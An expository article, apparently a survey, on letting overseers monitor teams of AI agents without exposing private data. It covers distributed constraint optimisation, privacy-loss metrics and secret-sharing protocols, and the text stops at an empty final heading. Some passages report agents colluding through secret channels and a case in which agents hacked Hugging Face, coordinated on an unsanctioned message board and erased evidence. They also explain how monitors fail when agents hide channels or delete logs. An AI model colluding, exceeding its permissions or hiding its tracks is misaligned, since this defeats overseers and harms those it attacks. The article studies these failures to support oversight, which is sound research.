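# Overseeing Cooperating AI Agents Without Exposing Their Private Data

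## What the overseer wants to see and what the agents must keep private

An AI agent is a program, now usually one that runs on a large language model, that carries out a task for a person or organisation and chooses many of the steps itself. Agents increasingly work in teams, where one splits up a job, others look up records or book appointments, and they pass data to each other. The overseer is the person or organisation responsible for noticing when a team goes wrong and correcting it, usually by reading the messages the agents send each other. But those messages often contain private data about patients, clients or employees, so reading them for safety also exposes that data.

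*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks inside agent teams, describes a hospital scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent, which handled verification. An auditor who checked only the confirmation would have missed the leak. Reading the agents' messages would have revealed it, but would also have shown the auditor the patient's medical record.

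### The trace and its channels

A monitor usually sits between the agents and the overseer. It is a program or party that examines the agents' activity and gives the overseer a verdict or report. The monitor and the overseer can be the same, but it helps to separate them because some techniques in later sections let a monitor handle data that the overseer never sees.

The monitor examines the trace, which is the record of the agents' messages, tool calls, memory writes, actions and outputs during a run. In the test bed that Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) present in *Terrarium*, for example, agents post to shared "blackboards", call tools and then act on a simulated environment, while the framework keeps transcripts for later forensics. Any path by which data leaves an agent is a channel. El Yagoubi and colleagues count seven: final outputs, messages between agents, arguments sent to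 outside tools, the data those tools return, shared memory, logs, and the files that agents leave behind. Logs are the overseer's main instrument, but they are also another place where the medical record is stored.

### Private from whom

People call a calendar or a medical record private without saying from whom, and with teams of agents this causes real confusion.

The familiar risk is that an outsider taps the network or breaks into a server. Encrypted connections and access controls protect against this as well as they do in any other system, and they need not limit what the overseer can see, since the overseer can hold a key.

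Secrecy between the agents' owners is harder. To arrange a meeting, two assistants working for different people must each reveal something about their owner's day. Encrypting the messages doesn't help, because the party who might learn too much is the intended recipient. Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005) addressed this in *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, an early attempt to quantify the problem. They contrasted security research, which had protected a collaborating group from outsiders, with their own aim of measuring how much privacy members lose to each other by negotiating. The problem is much the same with language models. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) have current models schedule meetings for users whose calendars no other agent may inspect, and no party has complete information.

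Agents may also need to keep data secret from the overseer, which is the main subject here. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) gives the examples of a bank under audit and a hospital that reports statistics to show that it meets healthcare standards. Each has to convince a third party that it complies, but holds client data that it does not want to share or is not allowed to. The hospital could keep its data private by checking itself and publishing the result, but the public would then have to trust the hospital.

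These kinds of secrecy can conflict. A trusted central scheduler hides each user's calendar from the other users by collecting all the calendars. An overseer who reads every message to keep agents from oversharing ends up holding more personal data than any agent.

Confidentiality prevents unauthorised access, while data minimisation limits even authorised parties to the data the task needs. In the hospital case, confidentiality held because both agents belonged to the same system and no intruder saw anything. Minimisation failed because verifying an appointment does not require a full medical history. El Yagoubi and colleagues define a test for minimisation, in which $V$ is the set of sensitive fields in a case and $P \subseteq V$ is the set the task requires. A leak occurs whenever a field in $V$ but outside $P$ appears in a channel, as judged by a similarity score above a set threshold.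 The permitted set can differ by channel, and they make it stricter for logs and saved files than for messages, even when an agent briefly needs the data. They link the test to Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "minimum necessary" standard in the American health privacy law HIPAA, and Quebec's Law 25.

The same is true of calendars, on a smaller scale. Zou and colleagues attach a private reason, sometimes a very sensitive one, to every commitment in their simulated calendars. The assistants may need to tell each other that Tuesday at ten is taken, but they never need to say why.

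Authorising an overseer to read everything settles confidentiality. Minimisation is harder to satisfy because it limits the overseer to the data it needs. Which data it needs depends on what it is trying to find out.

### Five questions an overseer may ask

"Is the team behaving?" is too vague to test a monitoring technique against. It breaks up into at least five questions, which need different evidence:

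1. Did the agents break a stated rule?
2. Which agent did it?
3. Are some of the agents colluding?
4. Is something happening that no rule foresaw?
5. Is the record true?

The overseer needs the least information when checking whether the agents have broken a stated rule. Someone writes the rule as an exact specification, and a monitor checks the trace against it. In Henzinger and colleagues' design, the monitor outputs only a flag, a single bit at each step that shows whether the specification has been broken so far. In the hospital, a specification might forbid any diagnosis field in a message to the verification agent. The overseer could then learn of a violation without reading the diagnosis.

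A flag for the whole team does not identify which agent was responsible, though. The scheduling agent sent the record, but a coordinator may have given it far more than it needed and told it to pass everything on. To assign responsibility, a monitor has to link an event to an agent and often trace the chain of delegation back, which requires keeping identities and some history.

Collusion occurs when a subset of agents, called a coalition, coordinates towards an aim that conflicts with their assigned task. Each step may follow the rules, and each message may look harmless. The evidence lies in how several agents' messages and actions fit together, so a monitor that sees one agent at a time may miss the collusion.

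Specifications don't cover problems that nobody foresaw. To find them, a person or a model has to explore the data without knowing exactly what to look for, or at least have statistics broad enough to show that something has changed. Data minimisation hinders oversight most here, because nobody can say in advance which fields the search will need.

The other four questions depend on the last one, because a monitor's verdict is only as reliable as the trace it examined. That trace may be incomplete, or an agent may have altered it. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators' reports found that the agents tried to hide or erase evidence of what they had done, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026).

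In its call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for tools that detect "undesirable or unanticipated coordination between agents" from partial observations of their traces, "ideally using privacy-preserving tools". It also asks for ways to trace a failure back to particular agents, interactions or delegation chains. These requests cover the questions about culprits, collusion and unforeseen trouble more or less directly. The word "ideally" suggests that the foundation expects a trade-off between privacy and oversight.

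### A scheduling problem in symbols

To say how much an observer learns, one needs a task in which the private data and the shared goal are both explicit. The standard choice is the distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP. Researchers on multi-agent systems studied it for years before language models arrived, and several groups now use it to test teams of language-model agents. Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, a survey of the field, define it by five components:

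- a finite set of agents;
- a finite set of variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each of them a decision that somebody has to make;
- for each variable, a finite domain $D_i$ of values it may take;
- a set of local functions $f_1, \dots, f_K$, each of which depends on only some of the variables, its scope $S_k$;
- a map $\alpha$ that assigns every variable to the one agent who controls it.

The agents must choose values so as to optimise the sum

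$$F(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_{S_k}).$$

The agents maximise $F$ if the functions are rewards and minimise it if they are costs. The survey also specifies that each function is known only to the agents whose variables it involves. An agent communicates only with its neighbours, the agents with whom it shares a function.

The running example for the sections that follow adapts one from Maheswaran and colleagues. Three assistants, A, B and C, each serve one user. They have to place two meetings, AB (between the users of A and B) and BC (between the users of B and C), in three time slots. Each assistant holds a private valuation for every slot, the worth to its user of keeping that slot free: 0, 1 or 2. The worth of the meetings is public; say each meeting is worth 3 to each person who attends. Suppose the valuations are these:

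| Assistant | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As a DCOP, this has four variables: the slots that A and B each record for meeting AB, and the slots that B and C each record for meeting BC. Each participant has a separate copy so that its valuations can stay private. Every agent in a function's scope knows that function, so an assistant must put its private valuations in functions of its own variables alone. The functions that agents share then require only that the two copies of a meeting match. One more function, private to B, prevents B from being in both meetings at once.

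If AB takes slot $s$ and BC takes slot $t$, with $s \neq t$, the sum comes to

$$F = 12 - v_A(s) - v_B(s) - v_B(t) - v_C(t),$$

where $v_A(s)$ is A's valuation of slot $s$, and so on. There are six possible schedules. The best puts AB in slot 1 and BC in slot 2, for a total of $12 - 0 - 1 - 0 - 1 = 10$. Anyone who could see the table would find this in a minute. The assistants cannot see it, and larger problems of this kind are NP-hard, so the agents may exchange a great many messages before they settle.

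Three slots with three possible valuations each give $3^3 = 27$ possible private states per assistant. Before the first message, B knows only that A is in one of these 27 states. If A reveals that slot 1 is worth 0 to its user, 9 remain. Privacy loss measures this narrowing on a scale from 0, when the observer has learned nothing, to 1, when only one state is left. For simplicity, the example hides only valuations. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (Léauté and Faltings, 2014) also treats the participants' identities, the existence of a constraint and the final decision as private.

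The formalism gives collusion a number as well. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, call a coalition $\Delta$-collusive if its choices pull the team's total at least $\Delta$ below what the team reaches in normal operation:

$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x}) \geq \Delta.$$

Here $x^*$ is the normal outcome and $\tilde{x}$ is the outcome when the coalition deviates and everyone else's choices stay the same. Suppose B and C have their own reason to meet in slot 3. If they move BC there, the total drops from 10 to 9, so the pair is 1-collusive. The definition depends on behaviour and not intent, so an honest mistake by two agents would get the same score. Computing $\Delta$ is a problem under privacy limits because it requires $F$, which consists of the assistants' private valuations, so the monitor must have those valuations or at least sums of them.

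### Parties that follow the protocol

Most privacy guarantees in this field depend on an assumption about how the parties behave. A semi-honest party, also called honest but curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. A malicious party departs from the protocol when doing so benefits it. Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitoring protocols are secure when the parties are semi-honest, but state that the protocols do not extend to malicious systems.

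Even where the assumption holds, Léauté and Faltings point out that an agent can follow an algorithm faithfully and still feed it false constraints. In the example, C's user would prefer slot 3, so C reports a valuation of 2 for slot 2 when the true value is 1. The schedule with BC in slot 3 now ties for best. If the tie breaks C's way, C's user is better off by 1, B's user is worse off by 2, and the true total falls to 9. C has sent every message the protocol called for, in the right order and format, so a monitor that checks the protocol finds nothing wrong. Léauté and Faltings add that an agent that overstates its constraints may leave the group with no solution at all, which discourages lying but does not prevent it.

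The assumption was reasonable enough for the classical algorithms, because a programmer had fixed what each message could contain and the program did as written. A language-model agent composes its messages freely and may do things nobody asked of it. Nakamura and colleagues tested for this by giving a secret channel to two agents with ordinary, cooperative instructions. In 11 of 19 models, the pair then did better relative to its teammates than it had with public messages only. This is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion, because 11 of 19 is close to chance and the extra room to talk may explain part of the result. The Hugging Face incident is much harder to dismiss. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI evaluation organisation and a colleague from Redwood Research, describes agents that coordinated the hack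 over several days on an unsanctioned shared message board.

Protocols for semi-honest parties can still be useful with such agents, because the party that has to be honest can be the software around the agent. This wrapper records what the agent does and runs the protocol with the monitor. It will report the agent's misbehavior correctly as long as all of the agent's channels pass through it and the agent cannot tamper with its code or log. The first condition fails if the agent can use a message board that the operator does not know about, and the second fails if the agent can delete log entries.

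## How much private data distributed constraint algorithms give away

In a distributed constraint algorithm, a programmer fixes the format of every message in advance, so it is possible to calculate what a neighbour can deduce from each one. Nobody can do this for free text. Privacy was one of the reasons for inventing these algorithms. The first constraint solvers sent all the constraints to one server, which "could learn everything about everyone", as Greenstadt wrote in *Privatizing Constraint Optimization* (2006). Distributed algorithms leave each agent's constraints with that agent, and researchers assumed that this made them more private. In 2005, Maheswaran and colleagues tested this assumption on two algorithms and found that it was wrong for both.

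### Measuring what an observer has learned

For this check they built a framework called Valuations of Possible States (VPS). An agent's private state is one of a known set of possible states, and every other agent assigns a probability to each one. The first agent puts a value on these probabilities according to how comfortable its user is with what the others know. Privacy loss is the drop in that value from the start of the negotiation to the end.

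In VPS, users can value the same belief differently. When a group is choosing a restaurant, for example, one user may want to hide a preference, while a vegetarian wants everybody to know theirs. VPS can also pool the beliefs of several observers, which is useful for describing a coalition or an overseer who collects the messages that several agents received.

Comparing algorithms requires fixed rules for the value. An agent in a scheduling algorithm learns mostly by ruling states out, so Maheswaran and colleagues based their metrics on how many states remain. Suppose an agent has $S$ possible states at the start, all equally likely to the observer, and $n$ of them are left at the end. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the losses are

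$$L_{\text{count}} = \frac{S-n}{S-1}, \qquad L_{\text{guess}} = 1 - \frac{1 - 1/n}{1 - 1/S}, \qquad L_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{\log_2 (S/n)}{\log_2 S}.$$

The counting metric is the share of wrong states that the observer has eliminated. The guessing metric depends on the observer's chance of being wrong when picking at random from the remaining states. Entropy measures the observer's uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

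In the running example, each assistant's 27 possible states amount to about 4.75 bits. Suppose C sends B a cost message that reveals how C values slot 2. That leaves 9 possible states, so B has gained $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The loss is a third by the entropy metric. It is 0.69 by the counting metric, because B has eliminated 18 of the 26 wrong states, but only 0.08 by the guessing metric, because B would still guess wrong eight times out of nine.

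Each metric also has a per-slot version, which applies the same formula to the valuations still possible for each slot and then averages the results. By all three per-slot metrics, C has lost exactly a third of its privacy.

None of these choices is obviously wrong, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. When Maheswaran and colleagues widened the range of valuations from three to seven, the privacy loss in one algorithm rose from 0.7 to 0.9 by the counting metric and fell by about 0.1 by the guessing metric. They thought the guessing metric was the easiest to dismiss, because it shows a loss of only 5 per cent when an observer has narrowed 10,000 possible states to 20. All six metrics treat every slot alike, so revealing an hour at a clinic counts the same as revealing an hour at the gym.

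### What a neighbour can deduce from each message

Four algorithms account for most of the measurements. We can follow them on the example by arranging the assistants in a chain, with A at the top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. Every assistant knows who attends which meeting. An assistant's reward for a meeting is the meeting's public worth, 3, minus the assistant's valuation of the slot.

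In synchronous branch and bound (SynchBB), agents pass a partial schedule and its running total down the chain. A tries meeting AB in slot 1 and sends B the slot and the total so far, $3 - 0 = 3$. B subtracts that total from 3 and learns that A values slot 1 at 0. B then adds BC in slot 2 and sends C a total of 8. C completes the schedule and returns a total of 10. B subtracts 8 from this and learns that C values slot 2 at 1. The agents then try other slots, dropping any partial schedule that cannot beat 10, and each attempt may reveal another valuation. When C fails to improve on the best total, B learns only a bound on C's valuation. B still learns about both neighbours because totals travel in both directions.

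In synchronous iterative deepening (SynchID), the agents also form a chain and take turns, but they pass reward totals only up the chain. C still reveals its valuation of slot 2 to B. A receives the sum of three rewards, two from B and one from C. With AB in slot 1 and BC in slot 2, that sum is 7. A can conclude that $v_B(1) + v_B(t) + v_C(t) = 2$, where $t$ is the slot for BC, but A does not know $t$. This equation rules out only 5 of B's 27 states.

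Adopt sends the same kind of totals upwards without making the agents take turns. In *ADOPT*, Modi, Shen and colleagues (2005) let agents act on conservative cost estimates before they are certain about the whole problem. The algorithm arranges the agents in a tree whose separate branches share no constraints and can work at the same time. Agents send messages whenever they are ready, so A may not be able to tell whether B's latest number already includes C's reward. A can then infer only an inequality, whereas under SynchID it could infer an equation. B has no such uncertainty about C, since C is the only agent below it.

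In DPOP, each agent sends its parent one table listing the best result its part of the tree can achieve for each choice the parent might make. C's table for the three slots is (1, 2, 3). B subtracts each entry from 3 to get all of C's valuations. B then works out the best slot for BC in each case and sends A the table (7, 7, 6). A adds its own rewards to get (10, 8, 8), picks slot 1 for AB and sends that choice to B. B then picks slot 2 for BC.

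The table below shows how many of the 27 states each observer still considers possible after this DPOP run, assuming observers know the algorithm and draw every valid conclusion from the messages they see.

| Observer | States left for A | States left for B | States left for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 10 |
| B | 17 | – | 1 |
| C | 24 | 24 | – |
| An overseer who reads every message | 17 | 1 | 1 |

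The average entropy loss over the six pairs of assistants is 0.32 when measured on whole calendars and 0.17 when measured slot by slot. The largest part of the gap comes from what A knows about B. A can narrow B's valuations to seven combinations, but every possible valuation of every slot appears in at least one of them. The per-slot loss is therefore zero, because that metric doesn't count what an observer learns about which valuations occur together.

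### Distributed algorithms against a central solver

These losses need a baseline, and the natural one is to send every valuation to one agent, who computes the schedule and announces it. With $N$ agents there are $N(N-1)$ pairs of an observer and an observed agent. The central agent learns everything about the other $N-1$, and nobody else learns anything. The average loss is therefore

$$\frac{N-1}{N(N-1)} = \frac{1}{N},$$

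or 0.33 for three agents and 0.25 for four. All six metrics give the same figure, because every pair is at either 0 or 1.

Maheswaran and colleagues compared this baseline with SynchBB and with OptAPO, whose agents begin by sending their constraints to all their neighbours. Three agents had to schedule one meeting for all three and another for two of them. OptAPO's opening exchange alone revealed everything in four of the six pairs, a loss of 0.67. SynchBB's loss was between 0.45 and 0.9 on every metric except guessing. The group's average privacy loss would have been lower if it had handed all the calendars to one member.

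Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms*, asked whether newer algorithms had the same problem. They tested Adopt, DPOP, SynchID and a modified SynchBB, which passes on only the slot assignments that the next agent needs. They used seven scheduling scenarios, four with three agents and three with four agents. For three agents, they varied the number of slots from three to seven, then the number of possible valuations over the same range. They used smaller ranges for four agents because seven slots would have required tracking billions of combined states. They ran each algorithm ten times per setting, always with the agents in a chain so that the results were comparable. A simulated observer turned each cost message into an equation or an inequality and deleted the states that conflicted with it.

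Measured by per-slot entropy, the study's main metric, Adopt lost less privacy than the central solver in all seven scenarios, and DPOP lost less in all but one. SynchID also did better than the central solver, but SynchBB often did worse. Greenstadt and colleagues attribute this to SynchBB's two-way cost messages. Results on the other metrics were mostly similar. The counting metric gave the highest losses, and by that metric even Adopt did worse than the central solver in the fourth scenario.

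The researchers expected DPOP to reveal a great deal because its messages are so large, yet it did nearly as well as Adopt. They also expected Adopt to do poorly because it sends so many messages, but the uncertainty about whose rewards each total contained more than offset this. In the first scenario, which has the same meetings as the running example, the privacy losses with three possible valuations were 0.18 for Adopt and 0.22 for SynchID.

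A programmer can easily destroy that uncertainty by accident, through a detail that people wouldn't normally think of as a privacy setting. Adopt minimises costs, so one way to run it on a scheduling problem is to turn each reward into a cost by subtracting it from a large constant. If the constant is 1,000, three rewards that add up to 7 become a total cost of 2,993. The receiver can round this up to 3,000 and tell that the total contains three rewards. When Greenstadt and colleagues gave the observer this knowledge, without otherwise changing the algorithm, Adopt's loss rose from 0.18 to 0.28, above SynchID's.

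The favourable results also depend on how thoroughly the observer reasons. The simulated observers used only the cost messages and fairly simple rules, so the measured losses are lower bounds. For DPOP, Greenstadt and colleagues also tried a brute-force method. They ran the algorithm on every possible combination of valuations, recorded the resulting messages, and kept the combinations that matched what an agent had received. This took days, compared with hours for the simple rules, and raised DPOP's loss to about the level of the central solver or above it. Similarly, in the running example, perfect reasoning over whole calendars gives a loss of 0.32, compared with 0.33 for centralising. Greenstadt and colleagues could not run the brute-force test on Adopt, whose messages depend on timing and random starting values, so its loss to a more thorough observer could exceed 0.18.

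The top agent in the chain lost no privacy in any scenario, and the other agents lost more the lower they were. The top agent's loss is zero partly because the measure ignores every message except cost messages. In the DPOP run above, A sends no costs, but its choice of slot 1 lets B exclude 10 of A's 27 states. Trees are faster than chains because their branches work in parallel, but DPOP lost more privacy on trees in every comparison Greenstadt and colleagues made. Each total near the top of a tree combines fewer agents' rewards, which makes it easier to separate into individual rewards.

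These figures come from a draft dated August 2005. The draft also states that Adopt and DPOP lose less than half as much privacy as the central solver, which is inconsistent with its own figures of 0.18 and 0.33 in the first scenario. *Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Greenstadt, Pearce and Tambe, 2006), the later conference paper, keeps the same question and the same two leading algorithms, but its abstract gives no figures and no longer mentions the inequality between agents. The ordering of the algorithms is probably more reliable than the exact size of the gaps.

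Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues drew a more guarded conclusion from their own later experiments in *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (2006). Decentralising protected privacy better only when the agents were also uncertain about the constraint graph, meaning who shares constraints with whom. That fits the result for Adopt, where privacy depended on agents not knowing whose rewards were in a total. This finding is less encouraging for anyone who wants to limit what an overseer learns, because the overseer usually set up the team and knows the graph.

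### One observer who learns everything

The average was designed to measure how much a group of equals reveal to each other, and it is misleading when applied to an overseer. The central solver's score of $1/N$ falls as the team grows, to 0.01 for a hundred agents, even though the central agent then holds ninety-nine complete calendars. The score is the same if everyone reports to an outside overseer instead. Each of the $N$ agents then has $N$ observers, and privacy is fully lost in $N$ of the $N^2$ agent-observer pairs, which gives $1/N$.

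Greenstadt and colleagues added a metric, MAX, that measures only what the best-informed agent has learned about the others. The central agent scores 1 by definition. Every distributed algorithm they tested scored lower, including SynchBB, which had often done worse than the central solver on the average metric. Distribution therefore always reduced how much the best-informed agent learned in their tests. But an overseer who receives everything also scores 1, however the agents divide the computation.

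An overseer that reads all the agents' messages learns only a little less than if it received their valuations directly. In the DPOP example, it ends up with B's and C's complete valuations and 17 possible states for A, an average entropy loss of 0.71. No single agent learns nearly as much. B knows C's valuations but little about A, and A still has seven possible states for B. The overseer can use C's table to interpret B's, then use B's final choice to resolve what remains uncertain. A distributed algorithm protects privacy by splitting the messages between agents, and a monitor that collects the whole trace undoes that split.

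The average and maximum privacy loss can differ widely even without an overseer. *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues, 2013) studied problems in which two agents may attach different private costs to the same joint decision. In its experiments, ten agents searched for the best solution, and the search stopped as soon as any one of them had gained more than a set share of the private information. On moderately constrained problems, where each agent objected to 30 per cent of the value pairs, the agents could reach the optimum with the limit at 60 per cent, while the average loss was only about 10 per cent. When each agent objected to half the pairs, some agent usually had to learn all the private information before the group found the optimum, though the average loss stayed much lower.

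In tests of two algorithms, the one with the lower average privacy loss usually had the higher maximum loss. In that algorithm, information moved only one way along the order of agents, so the first agent learned nothing and the last learned a lot. An organisation that chose its algorithm by average privacy loss would have unintentionally concentrated private information in the last agent.

In one comparison, a branch-and-bound search that kept agents' costs private did about 30 to 40 per cent more computation than a version whose agents disclosed all their costs at the start, and it sent nearly ten times as many messages. Each extra message gives an observer more to draw inferences from and the overseer more to store.

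### When the agents settle for a good solution

All of the algorithms above find the best solution if they run to the end, but finding it becomes impractical for large teams. Local search does not guarantee the best solution. The agents start from some assignment and keep improving it until they find no more improvements. In the simplest versions, they share little beyond their current choices and possible gains, so they reveal little about their costs. But an agent that lowers its own costs may unknowingly raise its neighbours' costs.

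MGM-2 lets agents change values in pairs, which helps them escape assignments that neither could improve alone. One agent offers a neighbour several joint changes, with its own cost for each, and the neighbour replies with the one that is best for the pair. Each offer therefore discloses several of the first agent's private costs.

Grinshpoun and colleagues measured the effect on three kinds of random problem, with 200 agents, ten values per agent and 500 instances of each kind. Over 200 cycles, agents running MGM-2 revealed most of the problem. With the three local search algorithms that Grinshpoun and colleagues had designed, agents revealed very little by comparison, nearly all of it in the first few cycles. By then they had settled on a solution and had nothing more to disclose.

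One of the three, MCS-MGM, also found the best solutions on all three kinds of problem. An agent running MCS-MGM discloses a cost only when a neighbour's change has raised the agent's costs by more than the neighbour last expected to gain. The neighbour then adds the disclosed cost to its own and may reverse the change. In the scheduling example, B would reveal nothing about its valuations unless A moved their meeting to a slot that raised B's costs by more than A had expected to save.

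This is good evidence that coordination does not always require much disclosure. However, Grinshpoun and colleagues counted the costs that agents sent to each other, not what an observer could infer, and such inferences had made DPOP look much worse. Agents can also learn from silence. If A moves the meeting and hears nothing back, A knows that the move raised B's cost by no more than A's last reported gain. An observer who collected such bounds over many cycles might learn more than the published curves suggest, although fast convergence leaves few cycles to collect them in.

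### Charging agents for what they reveal

The measurements so far assess privacy loss after it has happened. An agent could instead weigh the loss before it sends a message. Silaghi, Doshi and colleagues, in *Distributed Private Constraint Optimization Problem*, proposed combining privacy and solution cost into one criterion for the group to optimise. Savaux, Vion and colleagues (2016), in *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, object that the two costs arise at different times. The agents incur the solution cost once, when they accept a solution, but they lose privacy with every proposal, even one the group rejects. Two searches that end with the same schedule can therefore have very different privacy costs.

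They therefore keep the objective unchanged and change how each agent searches. In their example, three students who live in Paris, Berlin and Brussels must agree to meet in London, Madrid or Rome. Each student has a travel cost for every city and a penalty for revealing that cost, since it hints at where the student lives. The Brussels student first proposes Rome, with a travel cost of 230 and a disclosure penalty of 10, for a total of 240. Switching to London would incur both disclosure penalties, 10 and 80. Because the student does not know which of the two cities will be chosen, the student uses the average of their travel costs, 135. The new total is 225, which is lower, so the student switches. The Berlin student, who has already proposed London at a total of 220, considers Rome, calculates 265 by the same method, and keeps London. All three end up in London, the cheapest city for the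 group, and the Berlin student has never revealed the cost of going to Rome.

Savaux and colleagues added this rule to two local search algorithms and ran them on 50 random scheduling problems with ten agents. Privacy losses fell with both, and solution costs rose little or not at all. The cost per agent stayed at 5.11 for one algorithm and rose from 4.33 to 4.55 for the other. However, the experimenters assigned values to privacy at random. Real users would have to set these values themselves, in the same units as their travel costs, and few people could say how much hiding an appointment is worth to them.

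In a later version, *Distributed Constraint Problems for Utilitarian Agents with Privacy Concerns, Recast as POMDPs*, Savaux, Vion and colleagues (2017) also give each agent a reward for reaching an agreement and let it quit when the expected privacy cost exceeds that reward. For example, suppose a professor and two students are looking for a meeting time. One student has already revealed that 8 am is possible, at a privacy cost of 1, and would next reveal that 2 pm is possible, at a cost of 4. The student's total would be 5 if the others accept, or 7 if they refuse and the student has to disclose more. With even odds, the expected total is 6, more than the 5 that a meeting is worth to the student, so the student's agent ends the search.

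No time suited all three people in this example, so they lost no meeting when one student left early. If one had, the professor and the other student would have missed a meeting because of a calculation they could not see. An overseer could not see it either. If an agent withholds a proposal or leaves a negotiation to protect its user, the trace looks much the same as if it had done so to obstruct the others. To tell the difference, the overseer would need to know how much the agent values keeping each hour private, and a high value on one particular hour already suggests that something sensitive happens then. Encrypting the messages or adding random noise to them would let such an agent keep negotiating while revealing less, but it would also leave the overseer with less to read.

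## Solving constraint problems under encryption

The algorithms above leak because every cost message contains a number from which the receiver can subtract what it already knows. Secure multiparty computation hides such numbers by letting several parties compute a result from their private inputs while each learns only the result and what follows from it. Andrew Yao posed the problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. *Distributed Security* (2026) describes the usual test of security, which compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted party who collects the inputs, does the computation and hands out the answers. The protocol is secure if the corrupt participants could have generated everything they see in the real run from what the trusted party would have told them.

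### Four things to hide

Léauté and Faltings distinguish four kinds of privacy in a constraint problem:

- **Agent privacy** hides who takes part. Their example is a chief executive who has to schedule one meeting with a journalist and another with the head of a different company. If the journalist found out who else was involved, the planned merger would be out.
- **Topology privacy** hides who shares a constraint with whom. An airline that has a constraint with a certain airport probably plans to fly there.
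- **Constraint privacy** hides what the constraints contain, such as the assistants' valuations.
- **Decision privacy** hides the values that other agents end up with.

In the running example, full protection would prevent A from learning that C exists, that B has a second meeting, what B and C think of any slot, or when they meet. A would still learn when its own meeting with B takes place, and could draw conclusions from that. Léauté and Faltings call information that A can infer this way semi-private, because any algorithm that gives A a correct answer also lets A infer it.

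### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Suppose all three users have to attend one meeting, and their assistants need the total of their valuations for slot 1. The valuations are 0, 1 and 2, so the total is 3. With additive secret sharing, the assistants can compute this total without showing each other the valuations.

Each assistant splits its valuation into three shares that add up to it, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. A, whose valuation is 0, picks 41 and 83 at random. Its third share must then be 76, because 41 + 83 + 76 = 200, which counts as 0. Each assistant keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two.

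| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's 0 | 41 | 83 | 76 |
| Shares of B's 1 | 58 | 12 | 31 |
| Shares of C's 2 | 27 | 64 | 11 |
| Sum, last two digits | 26 | 59 | 18 |

The assistants announce their column sums, which add up to $26 + 59 + 18 = 103$, or 3 modulo 100. B received only the number 83 from A, and was equally likely to receive it whatever A's valuation was.

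The total still reveals some information. A knows that its own valuation is 0, so it can infer that B's and C's are 1 and 2 in some order. If A and C shared their valuations, they could work out B's exactly. This doesn't count as a flaw in the protocol, because they would learn just as much if a trusted party announced the total.

An overseer with a key to all the connections can read every message and work out every agent's valuation, while an overseer without one sees only random numbers. For example, if the overseer sees A receive 58 and 27 and then announce 26, the share A kept must be 41, since the sums are taken modulo 100. Adding the 83 and 76 that A sent out gives A's valuation, 0.

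### Comparing two totals

Addition is easy because each assistant can add its own shares without communicating with the others. But branch-and-bound search must also check repeatedly whether a partial schedule already costs at least as much as the best complete one found so far.

Suppose postponing the meeting has a cost of 5 to the group, which A, B and C hold as the shares 90, 47 and 68. Comparing individual shares doesn't reveal whether slot 1, whose cost is 3, is the better option. A's share of the slot's cost is smaller than its share of the postponement cost (26 against 90), B's is larger (59 against 47) and C's is smaller (18 against 68). Each assistant could instead subtract its postponement share from its slot 1 share and announce the result. The results, 36, 12 and 50, add up to 98, which stands for −2, so slot 1 has the lower cost. But this also reveals the size of the gap, and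 after enough comparisons the assistants would again be able to solve equations for each other's valuations.

The parties need a protocol that outputs a single bit. *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm* (Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai, 2019) uses a garbled circuit. The parties write the computation as a network of logic gates and replace the 0 and 1 on each wire with random keys. Each gate becomes four encrypted entries in shuffled order, and the keys a party holds decrypt only one of them. The circuit adds up the differences and outputs only whether the sum is negative, meaning that it falls in the upper half of the range.

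The journal version, *PC-SyncBB* (Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai, 2021), switched to a different kind of secret sharing, invented by Adi Shamir. The secret is the constant term of a random polynomial of degree $t$, and agent $i$ receives the polynomial's value at $i$. Any $t+1$ values determine the polynomial, while $t$ of them reveal nothing about the secret. To add two secrets, each agent adds its two values. If each agent multiplies its two values instead, the results are points on a polynomial of degree $2t$, so it takes $2t+1$ agents to recover the product, and the agents must exchange messages to bring the degree back down to $t$. There are only $n$ agents, so $2t+1$ can be at most $n$ and $t$ must be less than $n/2$, which is why the protocol needs an honest majority. With three assistants, $t$ is 1, so one assistant alone learns nothing, but any two can recover everything.

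To compare secrets $u$ and $v$ modulo $S$, the agents answer three easier questions, each of which compares a secret with a public number:

$$w = [u < S/2], \qquad x = [v < S/2], \qquad y = [(u - v) \bmod S < S/2].$$

If $u$ and $v$ lie in different halves of the range, the one in the lower half is smaller. If they lie in the same half, $u$ is smaller exactly when $u - v$ wraps round into the upper half. For example, 3 and 5 both lie in the lower half, and $3 - 5$ wraps round to 98, so 3 is smaller. The agents also keep $w$, $x$ and $y$ in shares and reveal only the final answer.

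### PC-SyncBB step by step

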